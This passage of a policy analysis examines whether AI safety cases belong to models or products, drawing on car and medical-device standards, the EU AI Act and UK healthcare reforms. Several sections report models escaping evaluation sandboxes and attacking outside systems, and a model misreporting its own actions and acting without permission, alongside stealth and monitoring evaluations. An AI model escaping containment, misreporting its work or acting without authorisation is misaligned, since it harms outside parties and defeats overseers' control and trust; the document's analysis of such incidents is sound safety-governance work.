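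How much this weakens the argument depends on what counts as severe, which the safety case does not define. The reviewers defined it as losses of over $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The Knight Capital incident falls below that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The CrowdStrike losses that the reviewers cite are far below it. DeepMind could reply that it meant harm worse than CrowdStrike, but it would then have to state how much worse and show that stealth is necessary for harm on that scale.

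The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow conclusion that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the conclusion that it lacked the relevant stealth in actual deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

Part of the difficulty was that the reviewers did not know exactly what DeepMind had tested as the "model" or what *U* contained, including who would use the model. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Gmail. Memory could matter too, since an agent that keeps notes for weeks may work out things about its situation that a model starting afresh each time cannot. In any case, the claim will not hold for long, because situational awareness makes a product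 more useful, and so the developer is working to increase one of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe.

The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide anything or had published it purely as research. They held it to the standard for a real deployment decision, which a research sketch could fail even if the inability argument is a reasonable idea.

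### Capability thresholds

Developers already rely on inability claims in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds. While a model tests below the threshold for cyberattacks, for example, its developer treats it as unable to cause that kind of disaster. Once the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are strong enough, and Stelling and colleagues recommend that the developer pause if they are not. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers typically run the tests during training and before and after deployment.

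OpenAI applied a threshold to its Astra model on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involved tools, applied its strictest isolation rules to the model, and kept a significant number of experiments on hold until it could move them to better-protected systems. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

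All this happened before any customer had the model, and it was prompted by what Astra might be able to do in any product. This is the strongest practical evidence for the model-level view, since OpenAI could not have waited for a stated use. But once Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI could no longer claim that the model lacked the capability. It had to rely instead on measures such as isolation and monitoring, which are part of the setting rather than the model.

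The thresholds are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds depended on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks. This is a serious gap, especially for inability claims, because a developer can show that a model lacks an ability only if somebody thought to test for it. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They are also becoming outdated, as OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

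A developer can also reject a model for its behavior rather than its capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the interview.

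OpenAI did not need to name a product to make this decision, because a model that misreports its own actions would make almost any product worse. Test results on a model can justify keeping it out of every product, but not putting it into a particular one. Passing the same tests, for example, would not have shown that the model was fit to write up consultations.

### Harm before there is a product

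In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past their controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They accessed a limited amount of private data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped their test environments and attacked outside computers, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. No one had sold these models for the purpose they were serving at the time, so it is hard to say what was unsafe if only a product in a stated use can be unsafe.

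Developers' own rules had only partly covered this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that the company has released to outsiders and, in some cases, models that it uses internally. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

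The proposed case has to explain how the developer keeps the model from learning bad behaviour, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, might undermine the case, the company must start a plan to pause every run that depends on it. These rules are sensible for an argument that can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI was still introducing them when it published them, so there is no record yet of how they work under commercial pressure.

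People who hold that safety always depends on context have a good reply to the incidents. A test environment is also a context, with a task, staff who run it, a network connection and outsiders who can come to harm. OpenAI blamed both insufficient security controls and models that advanced faster than it expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also assesses the system in its setting by judging at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

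The model that escaped its sandbox to publish its results helps separate the two explanations. Earlier models gave up when they ran into such restrictions, but the new one kept trying until it found a way through, so the change of model made a difference. Cutting the training computers off from the internet should also make a difference, even with the same model. The incidents refute the idea that safety questions begin with a customer's product, but they do not show that a model can be dangerous independently of any setting.

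If a laboratory's test environment counts as a context of use, as the reply holds, then the developer must make a safety claim for it, long before there is a product maker or a hospital to share the work. Anthropic took roughly this position in its 2024 sketches of safety cases. It adopted the usual definition, which ties a safety case to a use and a setting, and wrote that the argument should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe from either training or deploying a system.

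Feakins and colleagues would still object to a separate safety case for one stage of training. They criticise an earlier proposal for a "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next, and separate cases can miss this connection. OpenAI's guidelines are open to this criticism because they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI later required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage, but this would answer the objection only if the reviewers at each stage also check the assumptions made at the previous one.

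### Which harms suit a model-level claim

A model-level claim works best when the harm requires a rare and difficult ability, does not depend much on which product contains the model, and can be checked with a test that the model could clearly fail. Detailed help with making a nerve agent meets all three conditions. An office assistant or a consultation writer is just as useful if its model can't provide such help. The makers of those products will rarely have the expertise to test for it, but the model's developer can test once for all of them. General laboratory biology is less suitable because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a bioengineer needs most of the same answers as a terrorist.

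Developers can also make a model-level claim about child sexual abuse material, because producing it is harmful in any use. Many image models could produce it, though, so their developers can claim only that the models refuse. That claim is weaker than saying a model is unable to produce the material, since somebody may find a way around the refusal.

Cyberattacks are an intermediate case, in which safety claims about the model itself are becoming harder to support. Breaking into a well-defended network takes rare skill, and until recently a developer could plausibly argue that its model lacked it. But defenders use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses, so developers want their models to acquire it. Once a model has it, as OpenAI suspected Astra did, safety depends on who has access, what the model can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. The same will probably happen with other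 dangerous abilities that have valuable uses.

Inability claims don't suit most of the harms that worry hospitals, because no test will show that a model is unable to write a wrong dose or leave out an allergy. The developer can measure how often its model makes such errors, but the measurements become useful only when a product maker gets them from the developer and combines them with what it knows about its own users.

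## The view that a model provider is a component supplier and owes evidence

Car makers routinely buy safety-related parts from companies that don't know which car the parts will go into. The supplier tests the part and lists the conditions under which the test results hold, and the car maker checks that the car meets those conditions. People who see a model provider as a component supplier want a similar arrangement for foundation models. The provider would owe the product maker evidence about the model, and the product maker would still have to show that the whole product is safe.

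### Parts designed for an unknown car

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, calls a part developed without a specific car in mind a "safety element out of context". ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's trade association, explains how this works for software. Safety requirements normally come from the car, but the supplier doesn't know the car, so it assumes some requirements and develops the part to meet them. It also makes assumptions of use, which are conditions that the buyer must confirm. The supplier writes a safety case for the part and gives the buyer a safety manual listing the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use.

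The supplier also chooses how demanding the assumed requirements are, on a scale from A to D. The buyer can rely on the part up to that level only if the real system matches the one the supplier assumed. The buyer has to compare the assumed requirements with those of its own car and confirm every assumption. If something doesn't match, the buyer must reject the part or add safety measures. ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook this work. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip company's safety manual, makes the buyer responsible for verifying and fulfilling all the assumptions.

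ZVEI uses a steering column lock to explain safety analysis in general, but the example also shows why the assumptions matter. The lock must never engage while the car is moving. If the software that processes the speed signal wrongly reports zero, the lock may engage and the driver can't steer. ZVEI's remedy is for this software to report zero only after checking that the signal arrived intact. However, the check can't detect that a sensor sent the wrong speed, so the rest of the car also has to supply a speed signal that meets level D, the most demanding level. A company selling the speed software separately would list this requirement as an assumption of use. If a car maker missed it, the steering could lock while the car was moving even if the software had no faults.

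According to ZVEI, most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance with ISO 26262, although it is not a law, and a company that ignored the standard could have trouble defending itself in court after an accident. Suppliers therefore produce the evidence largely because their customers insist on it. A start-up that makes a consultation writer has much less influence over a large model provider than these customers have over their suppliers.

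An early paper, *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), analysed the difficulties of applying the arrangement across a supply chain of car makers, their direct suppliers and chip companies. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* recalls that many component makers were highly critical of the standard at first, because they often didn't know how a car would use their parts. Most now produce the extensive documentation it requires. So a supplier can provide useful evidence without knowing the final product, as long as it can state its assumptions.

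### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a different rule for parts that come without such evidence, which it calls "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, such as an ordinary operating system, and older software without adequate records of its development.

Under this rule, the device maker has to specify what the device needs from the software and record which version it uses. It also has to check whether any known faults the supplier publishes could lead to a hazard, and assess updates before adopting them. The supplier owes nothing under the rule and may not know that the device exists.

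Most foundation models fit the definition well, since they are generally available and their providers did not develop them for medical devices. The rule also helps small companies, because they can use an operating system in an infusion pump without the supplier's cooperation. If the operating system crashes, a separate circuit can stop the pump. The device maker doesn't need much evidence about the operating system if it can show that the circuit works.

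Car software engineers use the same approach. ZVEI allows them to include software that doesn't meet the safety standard, provided that it performs no safety function and can't interfere with software that does. This is difficult in a consultation writer, because writing down the correct dose is a safety function and the model itself performs it. The product maker could add a simple program that compares the numbers in the draft with those in the transcript. But a program that detected a missing allergy would have to interpret the conversation about as well as the model does. The obvious choice is another language model, but the product maker would then need evidence about both models.

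### What the provider knows and can repair

The main argument for putting duties on the provider is that it has information and abilities that the product maker lacks. Suppose a product maker finds that its consultation writer sometimes puts "fifty" in the note when the transcript has "fifteen". It can count the errors and add a warning, but it can't tell whether the cause was bad examples in the training data or a recent change to the model, or whether other products have the same problem. The provider can investigate all of this and retrain the model, which might correct the fault in every product at once, whereas each product maker could only build its own workaround.

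Testing by the provider could also cost less. As with tests of whether a model helps with nerve agents, the provider could measure dose errors once for all the consultation writers built on its model, and again whenever the model changes. The product makers would then only have to test what differs between their products.

Even so, the provider knows less about its model than a chip company knows about its chips. Engineers can estimate from a chip's design and components how often the hardware will fail, which is why Microchip's manual uses terms such as "Failure In Time". A model provider cannot calculate from the training data how often its model will write a wrong dose, so it has to run tests, as the product maker would. Retraining can introduce new errors, and these reach every product too. The argument therefore supports a duty to investigate, repair and share results more strongly than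 a duty to guarantee a low error rate.

### A safety manual for the model in a consultation writer

An invented consultation writer has two main parts. A speech recogniser turns the conversation into a transcript, and a foundation model turns the transcript into a draft note. The model's provider follows the car industry's method and supplies a safety manual with one assumed requirement: "The model writes a dose that differs from the transcript in no more than one of every 1,000 drafts that mention a dose." The manual also lists four assumptions of use.

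| Assumption of use | Can the product maker confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The model receives an accurate English transcript of a consultation with an adult | Yes, by comparing a sample of transcripts with the recordings and blocking other kinds of consultation |
| The product uses the model version and settings named in the manual | Partly. The product maker controls the settings but relies on the provider to announce changes to the model |
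| The consultations resemble those in the provider's tests in specialty, drugs and length | Only if the provider describes its tests in enough detail |
| A clinician reads every draft before filing it | Not by itself. The software can require a click, but the hospital has to find out whether anyone reads the draft |

The product maker then compares the manual with what its product needs. Its own safety case allows a wrong dose in at most one draft in 1,000, before a doctor reads it. This looks like a match, but the speech recogniser also makes mistakes. If it gets a dose wrong in one draft in 2,000, the combined rate is roughly:

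1/2,000 + 1/1,000 = 3/2,000, or about 1 in 667

This is too high, so the product maker must choose another model or add a safety measure. Suppose it adds the program that compares numbers, which catches half of the model's errors. The rate falls to:

1/2,000 + ½ × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000

The program does nothing about the speech recogniser's errors, because in those cases the transcript is already wrong and the draft agrees with it.

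If doctors then correct nine in ten of the remaining errors, one note in 10,000 will contain a wrong dose, which is the target. But the nine-in-ten figure comes from a test without the program. The program probably removes the errors that are easiest to see, so doctors may catch a smaller share of those that remain. The product maker has to test the doctors again with the program switched on. The provider could not have told the product maker about this problem, because it arises only when the parts are combined.

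The product maker can confirm the table's assumption about transcripts by itself, but to confirm the assumptions about the version and the tests, it needs information that the provider may not disclose. Renesas, another chip company, starts an impact analysis when an assumption doesn't fit a new context. A product maker can do the same only if it knows that something has changed.

The assumption about clinicians reading drafts is harder to satisfy, because the product maker does not control how doctors work. Microchip requires buyers to fulfil every assumption in its manual. If the model provider had the same rule, the product maker could not use the model. In practice, the product maker would pass the condition on to the hospital as an assumption of use for its own product.

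A provider could abuse this method by assuming that a qualified person verifies every word the model writes. Almost any error rate would then be acceptable, and the provider would not be held responsible for any accident. The method works only if buyers reject unrealistic assumptions, which they can do only if they can turn to another supplier or have a regulator's support.

### A part without a fixed specification

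The view's main weakness is that a general model has no fixed specification to certify. ZVEI's examples of safety elements out of context include microcontrollers and protocol stacks (software that handles communication between devices). A supplier can list what such a part does and define the correct result for each function, but nobody can make a complete list for a foundation model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools on this basis, because frontier AI can serve many purposes instead of performing one specific task.

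This causes a practical problem with functions the buyer doesn't want. Car parts often have unwanted functions too, because the supplier designs for many customers. ISO 26262 accepts such functions if the buyer can ensure they stay inactive. ZVEI suggests several ways to do this, such as having the compiler leave out unused code, or testing that the car's software calls only the intended functions.

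None of these methods works for a foundation model. A tool that writes consultation notes needs the model's ability to summarise but not its ability to diagnose. Both abilities use the same weights, so there is no separate diagnostic code for the product maker to delete. The product maker can filter the output and instruct the model not to diagnose, but it can't be sure that this will always work. If the tool adds "probable iron deficiency" to a note, it is using a function that the product maker didn't ask for and failed to disable.

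One reply is that the provider doesn't have to certify the model for every use. Component makers don't do this for their parts, and Renesas includes the expected use case among its typical assumptions. A model provider could publish a manual for using its model to summarise medical consultations and make no claim about legal advice. It would then have a definite task to test, and buyers would know what the evidence covered.

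I think this reply succeeds for some errors but not for others.

A dose in a note either matches the transcript or doesn't, so the provider can measure how often the model gets doses wrong. But two good doctors might disagree about which of a patient's remarks are clinically relevant, and narrowing the use doesn't specify which remarks count.

The reply also leaves out how the provider developed the model. Under ISO 26262, people other than the author review the requirements, the design and the individual software units. Auditors check whether the company followed its processes, and an assessor then judges the safety case, with more independence from the developers at higher safety integrity levels. Nobody can review a foundation model unit by unit, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a detailed design written by engineers. The provider can offer test results, known faults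 and a record of how it trained the model. For now, this evidence would make the model a well-documented part, but not a certified one in the car industry's sense.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU has put a limited version of this view into law. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. As Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, this duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Models already on the market when the duty took effect have a transition period.

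An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents of this documentation, including the tasks the model is for, its acceptable use policy, its architecture, the maximum size of its inputs, and information about the training and test data. The list does not include test results or error rates. The product maker in the example could therefore receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model gets a dose wrong. The general duty to explain the model's limitations may require more, but this is open to dispute.

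For products that the Act classifies as high-risk, Article 25 goes further and requires the product maker and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the product maker needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could include early access to a new version of the model, so that the product maker can test it before switching. But the Act leaves the details to the two companies, and a small product maker may not get much from a large provider.

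These duties also do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, product makers can rely on Article 53 but not on the stronger duties in Article 25.

Even after 2028, Article 25 may not help the maker of a consultation writer. AI in a medical device is high-risk only if an outside body must assess the device, and a tool that only drafts notes may not be a medical device at all. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that in the UK, which is outside the AI Act, MHRA doesn't regulate voice products as devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. If EU authorities did the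 same, the maker of such a tool would have no right to technical access under Article 25, although a wrong dose in its notes could seriously injure a patient.

Article 53 partly exempts openly released models. A provider does not have to give product makers documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Arab 48 notes that providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

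Article 25 also has an open-source exemption, but it expressly excludes general-purpose models, so the provider of an open model is still legally required to assist the maker of a high-risk product. But a product maker who downloads the weights may never have any contact with the provider, and so may have no one to sign the agreement with. In return, the product maker can keep the same version for as long as it likes and test it without permission.

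It is too early to judge how well the duty to inform product makers works. According to Arab 48, the European Commission is reviewing answers from more than 30 companies to requests it sent in late August 2026, but the requests concern safety and security measures and don't mean that any company broke the rules. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on transparency, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

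### Contracts in British healthcare

The UK has concentrated on contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), a group of regulatory experts, clinicians and industry figures, published 44 recommendations on 10 September. According to Mondaq's summary of Recommendation 28, these contracts should clearly allocate responsibilities, including who delivers the necessary risk controls and who meets the regulatory requirements.

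The Commission wanted to avoid leaving frontline staff "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as quoted by HTN. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) describes the related problem of "liability sinks", where clinicians and hospitals take the blame for an error that the AI system or the design of the wider system contributed to. In *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, reports its members' view that unclear liability creates a "climate of fear" for both developers and deployers.

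A contract of this kind suits the assumption that clinicians read every draft. The hospital could agree to check regularly how many planted errors its doctors catch, and the product maker could agree to train them and warn them about known faults. Mills & Reeve expects manufacturers may have to specify deployment conditions, training requirements and monitoring duties as part of the regulatory process. These would resemble the assumptions of use in a car supplier's safety manual.

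The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The law has not changed yet. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the government will set up a working group to clarify the responsibilities of manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. It plans to publish a full timetable by spring 2027.

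Recommendation 28 does not apply to the company that supplies the model. A product maker might promise a hospital three months' notice before changing the model, but the provider could withdraw that version after one month. The product maker can safely make the promise only if the provider has made a matching promise to it. The same is true of a promise to correct dosage errors caused by the model.

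The government has separate plans for foundation models. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that MHRA will explore guidance on how regulatory submissions should document a model's origin, dependencies and risks. The product maker would still do most of the work, as under the rule on software of unknown provenance. MHRA will also explore "master files", which would let a provider give evidence directly to the regulator, but these would be opt-in.

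## Why providers object to the role of component supplier

A model provider that can choose whether to supply evidence has several reasons to refuse. It may not know what its customers are building or, if anyone can download its model, who those customers are. The few customers who need the evidence may not pay enough to cover its cost. Some providers also want more control over the use of their models than a component supplier normally has.

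### Uses the provider cannot foresee

Providers and their trade bodies made the argument about unknown uses in 2022, while the EU was drafting the AI Act. The strictest duties in the draft applied to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and the European Commission's original text did not deal with general-purpose AI. In May 2022, France proposed to include it. France then chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. In the joint paper *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), the software trade body BSA and nine other associations urged lawmakers to reject the idea and keep an approach based on the risk of each use.

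OpenAI put its case to EU officials that September in a seven-page white paper. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) quotes one sentence from it: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." (GPT-3 was the language model that preceded ChatGPT.) Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines, arguing that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems.

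Perrigo (2023) made the white paper public in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, a *TIME* report that contrasted the paper with OpenAI's public calls for stronger rules. OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked it for an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU to avoid that its AI powered tools be considered high risk*.

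The providers' argument may be right even though they have a financial interest in it. The US government made the same case to the EU in October 2022. It had no model to sell, though it did have an interest in protecting American companies. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the government's claim that making every general-purpose provider carry out the Act's risk management would be "technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier may know little about how, or in what context, customers later use its system.

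This objection is partly right for the consultation writer. Risk management means repeatedly finding hazards, estimating the risks and reducing them, and a provider can't do that for a product it has never heard of. The provider doesn't know that one clinic treats children, or that the doctors in another have stopped reading the drafts. But it can measure how often the model gets doses wrong without knowing which hospital will use the tool.

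"We cannot foresee every use" is also a much weaker claim than "we could not foresee this use". The objection was more convincing in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Medical notes and health questions are now among the best-known uses of language models, and OpenAI itself publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about their health. A provider could reasonably say that it never expected anyone to control a pottery kiln with its model, but it could not reasonably say that about medical uses.

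OpenAI has drawn a different conclusion from the same premise elsewhere. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes it as writing that "we cannot predict all of the beneficial ways people will use our technology", or all the ways people will abuse it. It responds there by releasing systems gradually and improving them with what it learns. If real use reveals risks that no laboratory test could, a provider that runs the model for its customers has a reason to keep gathering evidence after release. It could then tell product makers things they could not find out alone.

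### Mozilla's division of duties

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepts in its policy paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that providers cannot see every use of their systems, but denies that this excuses them from responsibility. It argues that neither the provider nor the company using its system can meet all the duties alone, so each should have the ones it is best placed to meet.

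The paper rejects several drafts on this ground. Under the Commission's original text, a company that adapted a general model to a specific purpose would have taken on all of a provider's responsibilities, which would have burdened small firms most. The Council's version would have let the original provider avoid those responsibilities by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. Other proposals placed all responsibility on the original provider rather than the company that chose the use.

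Mozilla gives a hypothetical example from recruitment. Company A wants short summaries of job applicants' writing samples. It uses a model that company B runs as a commercial service, and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on samples and summaries from earlier applicants. Company A can't describe the model's architecture or the data B used for the original training, both of which may include B's trade secrets. Company B is unlikely to know how A intends to use the model and never sees the fine-tuning data, so it can't test how accurate the summaries are or plan how A's staff should supervise them.

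| Task | Company B, which supplies the model | Company A, which recruits with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account for the data | The original training data | The writing samples used for fine-tuning |
| Manage risks | Those from the model's design and development | Those from fine-tuning and use in recruitment |
| Test | The model, as far as B can without knowing the use | The adapted system, in real or nearly real conditions |
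| Arrange human oversight | Gives A the information it needs | Supervises the system throughout recruitment |

This division of the work answers the objection as providers stated it in 2022. Company B does not have to predict what company A will do, and the work that depends on the training data now gets done even though A has no access to that data.

Mozilla's argument is less convincing on B's formal assessment. Mozilla wants B, as the original provider, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the law's requirements, but admits that B can't test the use that makes the product high-risk. An assessor could examine B's records and general tests, but would have no agreed error rate to compare the test results with. The specification is again missing, and Mozilla's proposal that B meet the requirements "to the fullest extent possible" doesn't provide one.

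The table also divides the work between the companies, but some errors will be hard to assign to either one. Suppose A's summaries leave out the achievements of applicants who write in a second language. The cause might be the original training data, the earlier summaries, or the way the two interact. Each company would have carried out its own tasks and could blame the other. To find the cause, someone would have to run the same samples through the model before and after fine-tuning, which needs both companies' cooperation.

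The final Act is weaker than Mozilla's proposal, since its minimum list of documentation leaves out test results.

### Letting companies choose the provider by contract

Microsoft's recent lobbying in Germany concerns who should have the duties more than whether anyone should have them. In the German parliament's lobby register, its German subsidiary says it wants a sensible allocation of responsibility among providers of AI systems, users of those systems and foundation model providers, as well as sensible requirements for foundation model providers (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2024). In a paper listed there and sent to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025, it asks that companies be allowed to agree by contract which of them counts as the provider of a model.

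One company may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third sell access to it, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which of them is the provider. The companies could say which one is in a paragraph, and a product maker would then know whom to ask for documentation.

If a contract can assign the provider's duties, the stronger company could decide who takes them on. In Mozilla's example, a contract could name company A as the provider, and A would then have to describe to regulators training data it has never seen. A small firm that needs the model might sign anyway. A safer rule would let a contract transfer a duty only to a company that has, or will receive, the information needed to carry it out.

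### The cost of a few demanding customers

A provider may not want to produce evidence for a customer's product, even if it knows exactly what the customer is building. Evidence for a medical product requires specialist testers, careful records and staff to answer questions, and most buyers of a general model have no use for that evidence. The US paper on the AI Act called the proposed duties very burdensome, and industry has made the same complaint about medical regulation in Britain.

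The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026 (MHRA, 2026). Among industry respondents, 47% found the current rules somewhat restrictive and 18% too restrictive. Among patients and the public, 77% found them too loose or somewhat loose. The industry group included developers, trade associations and the bodies that assess medical devices, so the figures don't separate out the views of model providers. The question also didn't cover a supplier's costs.

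An invented example illustrates the commercial argument. A provider releases four versions of its model a year and spends £3 million on evidence about consultation notes for each version. Thirty product makers use the model for this purpose, and each pays £150,000 a year for access.

Yearly cost of the evidence: 4 × £3 million = £12 million

Yearly income from these customers: 30 × £150,000 = £4.5 million

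The provider would lose £7.5 million a year even if running the model cost nothing. It could reasonably refuse to supply the evidence, or forbid all medical use. With 300 such customers, the income would be £45 million and the problem would disappear. So the objection is strongest in small specialties, where product makers are also least able to pay for their own tests.

But somebody still has to do the work. Suppose that the provider's evidence would save each product maker £200,000 of testing per version. Without it, the thirty companies would together spend:

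30 × 4 × £200,000 = £24 million

That is twice the £12 million the provider would spend. If the product makers shared the provider's cost, each would pay £400,000 instead of £800,000. If they instead used only one version a year, each would need a single set of evidence, costing £100,000, but the provider would have to keep that version available and unchanged for the year.

The objection is therefore about who pays, at least when the provider can test more cheaply than its customers can. A fee could solve this, though thirty competing start-ups may struggle to agree on one, and some would wait for the others to pay. Testing by the provider could also be the more expensive option. If its tests resembled a product maker's consultations so little that they saved the product maker only £50,000 per version, the thirty companies would spend £6 million on their own testing, half the cost of the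 provider's evidence.

The cost argument is weaker for a provider that offers its own medical product, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, because it needs evidence about the model anyway and can then share it at very little extra cost. The provider may still be reluctant to share because the other product makers are now its competitors, but that reason deserves less sympathy from a regulator than cost does.

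### Publishers of open weights

A company that publishes its model's weights has no contract with the product makers who download them, receives no fee from them to fund testing, and often has no way to send them a warning. Making it a component supplier in the ordinary sense would give it duties to businesses it has no relationship with.

Mozilla worried that if publishing a model brought all of a provider's duties, researchers and volunteer projects might stop publishing for fear of liability, and AI research would become more concentrated in large companies. It proposed leaving openly released models out of its scheme of shared duties, provided that the publisher doesn't offer the model as a commercial service and that companies building on it can get the information they need to comply. A company that adapted such a model for a high-risk use would take on the provider's duties.

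The second condition shows that suppliers can provide much of the evidence without a customer relationship. Car parts suppliers write safety manuals without having seen the cars their parts will go into. A model's publisher could put a manual, test results and a list of known faults on the page where people download the weights. A product maker could confirm that it has the version the publisher tested by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the publisher lists.

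Other things do need a relationship between the publisher and the product maker, or at least a substitute for one. If the publisher discovers that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, it can add this to the list of faults, but a hospital is protected only if its product maker checks the list. The medical software standard already requires device makers to check faults that suppliers publish. Information also has to reach the publisher. If doctors in one hospital notice the confusion first, the publisher learns of it only if someone reports it, and product makers elsewhere stay unaware until then.

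So the lack of customers is a reason to excuse publishers from giving individual help, but not from documenting what they know. It is harder to say how much more they should be expected to find out. A university group can describe its training data but probably can't afford to test dosage errors across ten medical specialties, whereas a large technology company that gives its weights away can afford to. Mozilla's test treats the two alike because neither sells the model as a service. A rule that also depended on the publisher's resources would be fairer.

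Mozilla also assumed that open models come with more information than proprietary ones, but that depends on what the publisher releases. A product maker that has only the weights can measure how often the model gets a child's dose wrong, but it can't find out whether the training data contained many consultations with children. Knowing this would help it judge how far to trust the model on cases its test didn't cover.

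### Providers that want a say over use

The objections so far are that providers know too little about how customers use their products, or earn too little from that use, to take on a supplier's duties. Some providers also want to decide what customers may do with those products, which component suppliers rarely do.

OpenAI's white paper describes this kind of control. In 2022 the company required applications built on its tools to follow policies that excluded harmful or especially risky uses. It monitored and audited the applications to prevent misuse, and it released new products with tight restrictions that it loosened over time.

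One reason for this control is that the component arrangement assumes a well-meaning buyer. A car maker reads the safety manual because it doesn't want its cars to crash. If the buyer is running a fraud, better documentation of the model's abilities and limits makes the fraud easier. The provider needs to be able to refuse such a buyer.

The case is less clear when the customer means well. In a hypothetical dispute, a provider allows its model to draft consultation notes but not to decide which patients are urgent. A hospital group wants its note-writing tool to flag urgent cases. The provider argues that it has never tested this use and that a missed emergency could kill somebody. The hospital group replies that it employs the doctors, knows the patients and answers to the health regulator, while the provider has no medical authority.

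A careful provider should say that its evidence doesn't cover urgency. The hospital could then collect its own evidence, but a ban would prevent the use even if the hospital's tests went well. A ban might still be justified if the provider knew of a fault that those tests were likely to miss, and in that case the provider should disclose the fault.

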